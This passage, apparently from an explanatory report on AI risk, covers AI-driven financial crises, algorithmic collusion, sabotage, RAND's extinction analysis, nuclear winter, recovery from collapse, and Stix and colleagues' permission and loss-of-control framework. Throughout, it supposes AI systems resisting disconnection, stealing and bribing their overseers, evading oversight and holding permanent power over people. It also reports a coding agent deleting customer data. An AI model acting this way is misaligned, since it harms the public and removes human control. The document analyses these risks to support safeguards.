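Knight's staff had the authority to stop the software throughout, but they did not understand the fault and had not been told to disconnect it before investigating. A rule already required brokers to have automatic controls against such errors. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under that rule.

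A market-wide circuit breaker would probably not have helped, because Knight was buying some shares while selling others, so its trades were unlikely to make the overall index plunge. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. The market soon returned to normal, but Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a competitor the following year.

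A modern AI system might have noticed that it was buying the same shares repeatedly. But a misaligned AI might also have a goal that gave it a reason to stay connected, which Power Peg did not have.

### How AI could make a crisis faster

When a bank or fund hears bad news about a borrower, it has to decide whether to keep lending or withdraw its money. If other lenders stay, the borrower will probably survive and repay everybody, but if they are leaving, it is best to get out first. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in VoxEU's *AI financial crises* that AI could make these decisions so quickly that financial stress would develop in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. They also think AI could stabilise the system, depending on the goals people give it and how severe the shock is. A panic might never start if every lender's software quickly predicted that the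 others would stay.

Borrowing helps explain how selling spreads. Imagine a fund that owns $10 billion of bonds, having borrowed $9 billion to buy them. If the bonds lose 5 per cent of their value, they are worth $9.5 billion, and only $0.5 billion of that is the fund's own money. To get back to $10 of bonds for every $1 of its own, the fund must sell $4.5 billion of bonds. These sales push the price down for everyone else who owns them. Twenty funds in the same position would have to sell $90 billion.

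This happened long before modern AI. Funds with different methods sell at different times, and some buy while others sell, but Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expects most institutions to end up running the same few models because only a handful of companies make the best ones. World Commerce Review's *AI and systemic risk* adds that good early results could lead people to trust AI too much and take more risk.

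In August 2007, a group of American funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily within a few days, apparently because they had bought similar shares and at least one of them began to sell. Private investors who use chatbots could now cause the same problem. Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis* describes a warning about "vibe trading" from economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund. In vibe trading, people ask a chatbot for an investment strategy and follow it without much thought.

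An AI system trying to cause a crisis could also wait for a shortage of buyers. Danielsson argues that a shock that is manageable on a calm day can threaten the whole system if it arrives during such a shortage. The flash crash supports this, since the same mutual fund company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year without causing a crash, although it had sold more slowly.

### Collusion without an agreement

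AI traders could also harm a market gradually. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which two AI speculators knew what an asset would be worth at the end of each round. A speculator who trades heavily on this knowledge can earn more in that round, but also moves the price and leaves less profit for the other, so both earn more if both trade less heavily.

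The speculators used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. After each trade it adjusts one entry:

new value = 0.99 × old value + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best value available next round)

If the old value is 100 and the latest experience implies 200, the estimate rises to 101. The programs chose mostly at random at first and gradually shifted to the actions with the highest values. They could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

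Each experiment consisted of 1,000 runs. A run ended once the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million rounds, which took about 20 million to 50 billion rounds.

In a market with little random trading and many investors who ignored short-term news, the programs scored about 0.75 on a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel). Their profits were about 10 per cent higher than under competition. Each had learned to hold back as long as the price was consistent with the other holding back too. When Dou and colleagues pushed the price far enough from its usual level, both programs traded aggressively for about two rounds and then returned to restraint, much as human cartels punish cheats.

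With more random trading, the price no longer revealed what the other program was doing, but the programs still made excess profits. Dou and colleagues attribute this to "artificial stupidity". Sometimes an aggressive trade lost a lot of money through bad luck. The program then gave that action a low value and rarely tried it again, so it did not learn that the action was better than it looked. Both programs became too cautious, which increased profits for both.

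In both cases other investors found it harder to trade without moving the price, and prices became a poorer guide to what the asset was worth. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the researchers deny that there was any agreement or intent. This is a fair point about language and perhaps about blame, but it doesn't reduce the harm to other investors. The lack of an agreement also creates a legal problem, since competition authorities usually look for evidence that companies communicated.

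The result may not carry over to real markets, which have many more traders. The simulated programs colluded less when there were more of them, and they needed an enormous amount of practice to do it. The experiments are still relevant to whether AI systems with separate goals would cooperate, because the programs colluded without exchanging messages. But each program was only pursuing its own profit, which is very different from cooperating against humanity.

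### What regulators have found

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. The committee also said a trading system might learn that it makes more money when markets are in distress, and then act to cause distress. This would be goal misspecification, because the system's owner would have rewarded it only for profit.

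In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, listed dependence on a few suppliers, similar behaviour in markets, cyberattacks and poor models among the main dangers of AI in finance. It found in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms used AI. In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting to see what would happen, and called for stress tests designed around AI.

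In an October 2024 study of AI in capital markets, the International Monetary Fund reported that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed equity exchange-traded funds took more than a year. It thought AI could make markets more efficient in normal times but more fragile under stress, and suggested that exchanges review their circuit breakers.

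These warnings are about crises that AI could cause in the future, and they include little about how much authority firms have already given their software. In a 2024 survey by British regulators, three-quarters of the financial firms that responded used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55 per cent involved some automated decisions, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. Firms may have given AI more autonomy since then.

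The AI systems already used in trading vary in how much freedom they have. American regulators have allowed Nasdaq to use AI to adjust how long a certain type of order waits before it can trade, but the AI does not decide what anyone buys. In late 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts without human approval. Four lost money, including GPT-5, which lost more than 60 per cent, but the small stakes limited how much Nof1 could lose.

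Payment agents also have limits. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced systems that let AI agents pay by card within rules that the cardholder sets. Google followed in September with a standard under which the customer digitally signs a statement of what an agent may buy. A $200 spending limit would keep a single agent's mistake small. If a million copies made the same mistake on the same day, they could spend up to $200 million, which would be a serious problem for the companies involved but a small one for the financial system.

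### How well the safeguards would work

The American stock market halts trading after a 7 per cent fall, halts it again at 13 per cent, and closes for the day at 20 per cent. Trading stopped four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, and resumed each time. But a badly designed circuit breaker can cause the panic it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced one that closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors rushed to sell before the market closed. The circuit breaker shut the market twice in its first four days, and regulators abandoned it. AI traders might make such a rush worse if they were better at predicting a halt.

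Cancelling trades protects people only from the most extreme prices. In 2010 the exchanges cancelled only trades that were at least 60 per cent away from the normal price, so somebody who sold at half that price would have kept the loss. Position limits would have prevented most of Knight's losses if software had enforced them. But a limit applies to one firm or account, so a thousand AI agents could all sell at once without any of them exceeding its limit.

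Banks rely on deposit insurance, which gives customers less reason to run, and central-bank lending, which gives a sound bank time to raise money. Both have worked less well against withdrawals made by phone. In September 2008, customers took about ten days to withdraw $16.7 billion from Washington Mutual. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and were preparing to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning.

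American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, and most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the limit. The bank tried to borrow from the Federal Reserve but could not move enough collateral there in time, and regulators closed it on 10 March. Two days later the government guaranteed all its deposits, and most other banks survived. That was quick for government officials, but an AI-driven run could be over before they could meet to agree on a response.

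One proposed remedy is for central banks to create emergency lending that starts automatically and to connect their own AI systems directly to the banks' systems. This could stop a run that people would be too slow to stop. But software would then control the financial system's last line of defence, and a fault in that software could do more damage than the crisis it was meant to prevent.

### Theft and sabotage

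A very large theft can leave the rest of the financial system unharmed. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Bybit borrowed money to cover the loss and stayed open. An AI system could steal more often than human hackers, but each theft would give investigators another chance to find the weakness the AI was exploiting.

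Sabotage could do more damage, because banks need incoming payments to make their own. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that if one of the five most active American banks could not send payments for a day, this would affect 38 per cent of the banking network on average. The effect would grow if other banks became nervous and held on to their money. Attackers might be able to break into banks. One expert told 80,000 Hours that red teams, security staff who test defences by attacking them, frequently succeed.

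The worst sabotage would probably be to change account records gradually. A central bank can lend to a bank that has run out of money, but neither lending nor deposit insurance works well if nobody knows how much each customer had. American banks can keep offline copies of their customers' accounts for this reason. But if an intruder had been altering balances for months, recent copies would also contain the false figures. Staff would have to check the copies against statements, receipts and other banks' records, which could take weeks.

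### Hidden wealth and lasting dependence

People who think an AI could take over emphasise that money can buy computers, workers and influence. Even people can build up large financial positions in secret. In early 2021 the American investment firm Archegos controlled shares worth more than $100 billion, mostly through contracts with several banks. Each bank knew about its own contracts but not the full extent of Archegos's contracts with the other banks. When some of the shares fell in March, Archegos could not pay the banks, which lost more than $10 billion between them.

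The Archegos case also suggests how such wealth can disappear, since the firm relied on borrowed money and collapsed within days. A patient AI system might avoid debt and grow through profits alone. The Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, earned about 66 per cent a year before fees over three decades. At that rate, $1 billion would become more than $100 trillion in 23 years. But Medallion's managers kept the fund to about $10 billion because larger trades would have moved prices against it. A better trader would face the same problem at a larger size, so to keep growing, an AI system would eventually have to own and run businesses, where its activities would be easier to notice.

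Financial institutions could come to depend on AI openly for allocating capital. Banks might use it to decide who gets a loan, and pension funds to decide which companies to own. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors relied similarly on credit rating agencies, whose models greatly underestimated the risk of mortgage investments. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

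No circuit breaker could have corrected that mistake, because it developed over years and builders had already put up the houses. If AI made most of these decisions, people might also lose the ability to tell when it was wrong. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people could have little say over what the economy produced even if AI's allocation made everyone richer.

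### From a financial collapse to an existential catastrophe

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) lists financial systems alongside nuclear command and power grids as places where losing control of AI could lead to catastrophe. But it treats economic collapse by itself as a large-scale harm short of extinction.

The history of depressions supports that distinction. Between 1929 and 1933 the American economy shrank by about a quarter, thousands of banks failed and unemployment reached roughly 25 per cent. Output returned to its 1929 level by 1936. Life expectancy rose during the worst years, although suicides increased. Recovery can take much longer, as in Greece, whose economy was still smaller in 2024 than in 2007. But a country whose banks fail still has the farms, factories and skills it needs to recover.

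A financial disaster would therefore be existential only if it caused something else, such as a war. Germany's banking crisis of 1931 deepened a depression that helped the Nazis, whose share of the vote rose from under 3 per cent in 1928 to 37 per cent in July 1932. Economists have found that the Nazi vote rose more in places more exposed to the failure of a large bank. But many other countries went through the Depression without electing a dictator, and the financial crisis of 2008 did not lead to a war between major powers.

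Each additional step also makes the whole path less likely. If an AI-caused crash had a 5 per cent chance of leading to a global depression, and such a depression raised the chance of nuclear war by 1 percentage point, the crash would raise the chance of nuclear war by 0.05 percentage points. These figures are illustrative. Even an increase that small would matter given what is at stake, but most of the danger would still come from the nuclear weapons.

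Payments could also fail for so long that food and fuel stop moving, though people can sometimes keep trading without banks. When a strike closed most of Ireland's banks for about six months in 1970, people accepted each other's cheques, often with the help of shopkeepers and publicans who knew which customers could be trusted to pay. This would be harder in a modern city, where people use less cash and fewer cheques, and supermarkets depend on computers to order their stock. A government could still ration food and order suppliers to keep delivering in return for a promise of later payment. Many people could die if it was slow to do so, especially if the power had failed as well. Human extinction would require these measures to fail almost everywhere for a very long time.

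Lasting AI ownership of the economy is the most plausible way for finance to contribute to an existential catastrophe, because it could disempower people without killing anyone or causing a crash. But ownership lasts only as long as courts and police enforce it. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Russia did not get the money back despite having nuclear weapons. An AI system that owned most of the world's companies could lose them in the same way if governments were willing to act and still had officials, soldiers and police who would carry out their orders.

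## Whether the worst outcomes would be permanent

Many people who accept that AI could gain control of important weapons, or start a war by mistake, still expect humanity to recover. Recovery might fail after a nuclear war because survivors would face cold, hunger and ruined industry. It might also fail if an AI system took power, because the system could stop people from rebuilding their own institutions.

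### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out.

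*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report, tried to disprove the hypothesis that no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. It examined how an AI system might exploit nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill every human being. It considered only whether the system could succeed, not whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

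Vermeer's team imagined a system that could launch the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland with radiation. Even if the system aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. They concluded that some people would probably survive and might eventually restore the population.

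RAND also examined three ways AI might cause a nuclear war, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes from the report. A government could deliberately include AI in its nuclear decisions, an AI system could deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or it could break into command systems. RAND regarded deception and break-ins as serious risks but found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction by any of the three.

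The findings on the other two threats were less reassuring. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but RAND could not rule out a combination of engineered diseases that killed almost everyone. To cause extinction, the AI system would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. RAND also concluded that somebody could make the Earth uninhabitable by releasing enough of certain greenhouse gases. It called this a true extinction threat that could disprove its hypothesis, although AI's role was unclear.

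According to RAND, an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

AI's need for human maintainers is a particularly serious obstacle to extinction. A disaster that killed most people would also kill many of those who run power stations and data centres. RAND expected that the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down, which would leave no people or machines to hunt the survivors.

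It is less clear that an AI system would need to aim for extinction to cause it. Vermeer argues that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident because each would be so hard to carry out. But *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) describes a system that alters the environment on a huge scale for some other purpose and is indifferent to whether people survive. Humans have unintentionally driven many species to extinction in this way. Vermeer's argument is convincing for the methods RAND studied, but much less so for a future in which machines run most of the world's industry.

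Today's AI systems are far from meeting all four conditions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first need to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had crude versions of some of these abilities, but they ran on computers that people powered and repaired.

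### How bad a nuclear winter would be

Most deaths after a large nuclear war might come from hunger. Burning cities produce soot, which absorbs sunlight. Rain soon removes soot from the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain, can stay for years and cool the ground. Scientists call severe cooling of this kind nuclear winter.

Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, estimated how many people might starve after a nuclear war. They combined a climate model with models of crops and fisheries, and assumed that countries stopped trading food. They considered six wars that put between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. They estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion, and found that wasting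 less food would not help much.

Even if the larger figure is right, more than a billion people would survive. In the simulations, Australia still grew enough wheat to feed its population, although it might have to cope with large numbers of refugees.

Besides the cold, survivors could face more ultraviolet radiation from the sun, because the soot would heat the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which normally blocks much of it. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) describes simulations in which the largest war destroyed up to about 75 per cent of the world's ozone. The soot would initially block some of this radiation, but as it cleared, people could face dangerous sunlight just as the growing seasons began to improve.

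Scientists disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to do this. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 weapons. They estimated that about 0.2 million tonnes of soot would reach the stratosphere, whereas earlier studies of a similar war had assumed about 5 million. Critics replied that Reisner's team had modelled an area with much less to burn than a dense Asian city.

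In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) writes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He suspects that the laboratories' interests affect their scientists' judgement, because a first strike is of little use to a country that would starve even if the attack succeeded. That suspicion doesn't settle the physical question of how high smoke would rise, and Ross also writes that neither side has been politically neutral and that criticism of the civilian scientists is not always dubious.

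Real fires provide evidence for both sides. When Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, some scientists feared widespread cooling, but most of the smoke stayed in the lower atmosphere. But in 2017, forest fires in British Columbia sent smoke up to about 12 kilometres. Sunlight warmed the smoke, and it rose to about 23 kilometres within two months, much as the nuclear winter models predict.

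The most thorough recent review is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how many people would die. It found that scientists understand the climate much better than they understand city fires or how people would respond, and that the uncertainties compound at each step. For example, if estimates of how much would burn, how much of that would become soot and how much of the soot would reach the stratosphere could each be off by a factor of two, the combined estimate could be off by a factor of eight.

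Researchers are working on some of these steps. *COMBUST* (2025), for instance, maps the amount of burnable material in built-up areas of the United States. A UN scientific panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

A plausible nuclear war today would also be smaller than the wars that scientists studied in the 1980s. The largest of the National Academies committee's four scenarios involves 2,000 warheads, compared with about 4,400 in the worst case that Xia and colleagues modelled. The committee assumed that countries would use only half of their stockpiles and that all the targets would be in the Northern Hemisphere. RAND's hypothetical attack with every warhead would be far larger. But doubling the smoke might not double the cooling, because the effect may level off once the smoke is thick enough.

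Even the scientists who predict the worst famines expect many survivors, so the dispute over soot matters less to the risk of extinction than it might seem. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, says it is careless to call nuclear war an existential risk. That judgement is reasonable if only extinction counts, but under the broader definition it also depends on whether the survivors could rebuild.

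### Recovering from a collapse

Civilisation has never collapsed everywhere at once, so the evidence on recovery is indirect. Arithmetic suggests that a small number of survivors would not by itself prevent recovery. If 800,000 people survived and their population grew by 1 per cent a year, it would return to 8 billion in about 930 years. At 0.1 per cent a year, closer to the rate before modern medicine and industry, it would take about 9,200 years.

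Another disaster might kill the survivors before then. RAND warned that a smaller population would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long humans and their close relatives have existed. At that rate, the chance over 9,200 years would be at most about 1 per cent. But the estimate does not cover dangers people create, such as leftover weapons, and it might understate the risk if the survivors lived in only a few places.

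Past recoveries suggest that even severe losses need not be permanent. Europe lost at least a third of its population to the Black Death in the 14th century, but kept its farms, cities and universities. After the palaces of Bronze Age Greece fell in about 1200 BC, the Greeks lost the ability to write for some 400 years, and then adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians. A worldwide collapse, however, might leave survivors without the kind of institutions Europe kept or neighbours like those the Greeks learned from.

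Survivors of a modern collapse would inherit books, improved crops and enormous amounts of refined metal, and they would know that vaccines and electric motors are possible. But earlier generations have already used up much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. Modern equipment also depends on fuel and on parts from many countries. A hospital generator, for example, would stop when its fuel ran out.

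Some countries might avoid collapse and help the rest. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself in a nuclear winter if all its foreign trade stopped. Other researchers have looked for foods that people could produce with very little sunlight, such as seaweed. But producing some of these foods depends on industry, energy supply and trade, and *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* notes that it is very uncertain how much of these would survive.

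Recovery also does not require restoring today's governments and technology. Sienicki and Sienicki consider a collapse irreversible only if humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable future. By this definition, a world of small farming towns could still recover. A billion survivors seem more likely than not to recover eventually, and the chance would be lower with a few thousand. Nobody has good enough evidence to estimate either probability precisely.

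A human opponent can also prevent recovery. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite research finding that epidemics killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Many of the surviving populations later grew, but they did not regain control of most of their land, because colonists had taken it. An AI system that survived a catastrophe and wanted to keep its power could similarly prevent an otherwise possible recovery.

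### Why a ruler would not have to kill everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replied that RAND had asked the wrong question. It argued that people who take over a country seldom kill everyone in it, and instead show enough force to make further resistance seem hopeless.

The Observatory gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people in a country of about 9 million, or roughly one in 8,000. The Netherlands then surrendered. If an AI system could take power in a similar way, it would need to destroy far less than RAND assumed.

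RAND considered isolated communities a major obstacle to extinction, because an AI system would have to find them while its own power supply was failing. A system that already ruled the world could keep its power stations running and search for as long as necessary. Even if it never killed anyone, people would still have lost control of their future.

The Observatory also objected that an advanced AI system need not limit itself to the three threats RAND studied. This is true, but a danger from unknown methods is hard to assess, as with the inventions Soares expects from a superintelligence. The argument about surrender is stronger because it does not depend on new technology.

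RAND chose to study extinction and did not claim to cover every bad outcome. The possibility that people would surrender therefore does not make its analysis of nuclear weapons wrong, but its conclusion provides little reassurance about permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that avoiding one kind of existential catastrophe does not establish that humanity has avoided the others.

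German rule of the Netherlands lasted only five years, and ended because countries that Germany had not conquered defeated it. The bombing helps explain how a ruler can gain control with little killing, but not how the ruler could keep it forever.

### What could make AI rule last

No government lasts forever, and as the philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity's extinction is inevitable too. AI rule would therefore be an existential catastrophe if it lasted long enough to destroy most of what humanity could otherwise have achieved. A thousand years of AI rule would be terrible, but people might still have most of their future left. If humanity could expect another million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, those thousand years would be only 0.1 per cent of them.

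Human dictatorships often end when the dictator dies and rivals fight over the succession. Others end when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, a neighbouring country invades, or the government can no longer pay the police. An AI system would not grow old, and could pass its goals on to an exact copy. If it commanded automated forces, there would be no soldiers to change sides. If it ruled the whole world, no free country would be left to help a rebellion.

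Its rule could still end despite these advantages. Copies of the system could develop different goals as they learned from different experiences, and then compete with each other. A software fault that would matter little in one copy might disable a million of them on the same day. People might also find an error that let them give the system orders, and they could keep searching for centuries.

The system, too, would have time to learn from failed attempts to overthrow it and fix its weaknesses. If each generation had a 10 per cent chance of overthrowing it, people would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding within ten generations. If the system improved its defences so that this chance halved with every generation, people would have only about a 19 per cent chance of ever succeeding. Permanence therefore depends less on the system's initial strength than on whether it gets stronger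 faster than its opponents.

### Whether weapons would be enough

An AI system that controlled a nuclear arsenal could frighten people into obedience, but its computers would still need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Companies usually replace servers after five or six years, and making advanced chips requires specialised machines, very pure chemicals and thousands of skilled workers in several countries.

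Weapons need maintenance. Most modern nuclear warheads use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and half of any supply decays in about twelve years. Missiles, radars and drones also wear out. A system that captured every weapon in the world but could not repair any of them would have to win before too few still worked.

A large nuclear attack could also destroy the power grid and factories that the AI system depended on. People might therefore doubt that the system would carry out a threat to launch one, so a threat against one distant city at a time would be more credible.

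People would have some power over an AI system that needed their work. They could strike, do the work badly or damage the machines. But the system could try to force them to work, as human rulers have done for centuries. Someone who secretly damaged a power station would also risk punishment, while everyone else would share the benefits.

In September 1944, about 30,000 railway workers in the German-occupied Netherlands went on strike to help the Allied advance. The Germans brought in their own railway staff to keep military trains running, and stopped food shipments to the western Netherlands. The following winter, about 20,000 people died of hunger. The strike caused the Germans real difficulties but did not end the occupation, partly because they could replace the workers they most needed.

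An AI system could do the same if it had enough robots. Until then, it would need human workers, which would give people some influence, although not necessarily enough to free themselves. That influence would end once robots could run the mines, power stations and chip factories, and build more robots.

RAND's four conditions therefore have different implications for extinction and for lasting rule.

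| RAND's condition | To cause extinction | To rule permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Killing everyone, according to RAND | Any goal that makes it worth keeping power |
| Control of physical systems | Enough to reach every community | Enough to defeat resistance and keep industry running |
| Persuasion and deception | Until the attack can no longer fail | Mainly until its power is secure |
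| Running without human maintainers | Essential before the last people die | Unnecessary at first, if it can make people work for it |

An AI system could be able to rule people well before it could operate without them. This supports the Observatory's argument that disempowering humanity requires less than making it extinct. But a system that still depended on human workers would be easier to overthrow, so its rule could be temporary.

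Money could matter more than weapons in making an AI system's control permanent, because the system could buy automated factories, power stations and mines years before anyone tried to remove it. If it also commanded the forces guarding those sites, it would be much harder to remove than a system that had captured only missiles.

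## How the powers granted to a system set the damage it can do

Few AI systems control anything as important as a power station or a missile, so most of their faults do little harm. For example, when users asked some older OpenAI models about one rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. This was only a curiosity in a chatbot, but a similar fault in software that interprets radar signals could put bombers on alert.

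The same model with the same fault could do different amounts of damage in two places, depending on what people had connected it to, how quickly its errors took effect and whether anyone could reverse them.

### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues note that researchers do not agree on which abilities would let an AI system cause a loss of control, or how much of each it would need. They therefore focus on conditions outside the model, which its owners can change today.

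The damage a system can do depends partly on its deployment context, meaning the use people put it to and the setting in which it runs. An AI model that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than the same model in the army's targeting system. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably have severe effects and could spread before anyone had time to stop it. A model in such a context is not necessarily more likely to malfunction.

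An affordance is a means of affecting the world, such as an internet connection, and a permission is authority to use it in a particular way. To publish posts on a social media site, for example, a system needs both a way to reach the site and permission to publish posts, not only to read them.

Stix and colleagues illustrate their method with an AI assistant that manages its owner's email. The owner plans to give it access to the internet, files and a calendar, and permission to delete messages. But it doesn't need the internet to answer email, and it can tidy the inbox by archiving messages, which the owner can retrieve later. The owner could also restrict it to one folder of files, let it see when the owner is busy but not why, and approve each message before it goes out. These changes reduce the harm the assistant could do without making it better behaved.

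A bank could apply the same reasoning to an agent that pays suppliers. The agent would need to pay firms on an approved list but not to add firms to it.

### Putting a price on loss of control

Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A deviation does little harm and is easy to contain, as when Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's data. A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

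These degrees came out of their review of 130 works. They kept only passages that explained in detail how an outcome would come about and that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control from policy documents. This left 40 scenarios, including 12 whose cost they could estimate. Of those 12, eight were bounded, the four that ended in extinction were strict, and none was a deviation.

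They then turned each estimate into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

On this logarithmic scale, a cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion, slightly more than the estimated cost of human extinction, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points.

The boundary between a deviation and a bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion. In 2011 American security agencies treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted this figure for inflation. The boundary's score is 100 × log(1.4 billion) ÷ log(550 trillion), or about 62. Knight Capital's trading loss of $460 million in 2012 would score 59 and count as a deviation, even though it nearly destroyed the company.

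The table applies the formula to this loss and to several cost estimates that Stix and colleagues used.

| Event | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's trading loss | $460 million | 59 |
| Boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control | $1.4 billion | 62 |
| An AI system steals money and bribes its overseers | $3 billion | 64 |
| An AI email tool makes many Americans anxious | $6.3 billion | 66 |
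| AI systems escalate a clash between the United States and China | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| The COVID-19 pandemic | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

Money is a poor measure of some of these harms. In the theft scenario, an AI system copies itself to other computers, steals billions of dollars, pays people to approve its work and empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it. This is close to the takeover through money that Carlsmith and Karnofsky describe, but the scenario scores just 2 points above the boundary because the estimate counts only the stolen money. The clash between the United States and China scores less than COVID-19 because the estimate counts lost trade but not the direct costs of fighting.

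The figure for extinction is the average of the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and a $600 trillion estimate that values a human life at $50,000. American government agencies usually value a life at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives would be worth $80 quadrillion, which would score 115 on a scale that ends at 100. The logarithmic scale also gives very different disasters similar scores. COVID-19 scores only 11 points less than extinction, although the great majority of people survived it.

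A more basic problem is that Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and for persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. They argue that harm usually costs more if it takes longer to stop, though they acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure. But severity and persistence don't always increase together. A mistaken missile strike could be over within half an hour and cost trillions of dollars. The email tool gradually makes people more distrustful, and it takes years for everyone to notice, yet the estimate includes only one year of medical bills.

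The three degrees are more useful than the score because people can judge whether they could contain a disaster without putting a price on it. Looking separately at the factors that a single price combines helps explain why only some faults stay contained.

### How much, how fast and how many

Suppose 40 firms use the same AI trading agent, and a fault makes it lose $1 million a minute at each firm. If the firms take 15 minutes to stop it, they lose $600 million in total ($1 million × 15 × 40). Halving the rate of loss, the time taken to stop the agent or the number of firms would halve the total.

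A cap limits the size of the agent's authority. If separate software disconnects the agent once it has lost $5 million, each of the 40 firms loses $5 million, for a total of $200 million. The cap works even if nobody notices the fault. But it has to account for what the agent could still lose as well as what it has already lost. An agent that had borrowed heavily to buy shares could go from a $1 million loss to a $50 million loss in one sudden fall in prices, before the software could disconnect it.

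Without a cap, the damage depends on how quickly people act. The 15 minutes include the time staff take to notice the fault, decide what to do and do it. If they spend eight minutes noticing, six deciding and one disconnecting the agent, a faster off switch would save at most one minute, and letting junior staff disconnect it without asking a manager would save much more time.

Barrett and colleagues study such delays with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that treats a system as a loop. In their version, human controllers send instructions to a process that contains an AI system and receive information about what it is doing. An accident can happen if the controllers omit a necessary instruction, give a harmful one, give one at the wrong time, or keep one in effect for too long or too short a time. This can happen even if every part of the loop works as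 designed.

The main example is an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag plans for bombings. The suspects start using new code words. The staff notice and rightly decide to update the agent, but testing and approval take time, and meanwhile the agent misses threats that use the new words.

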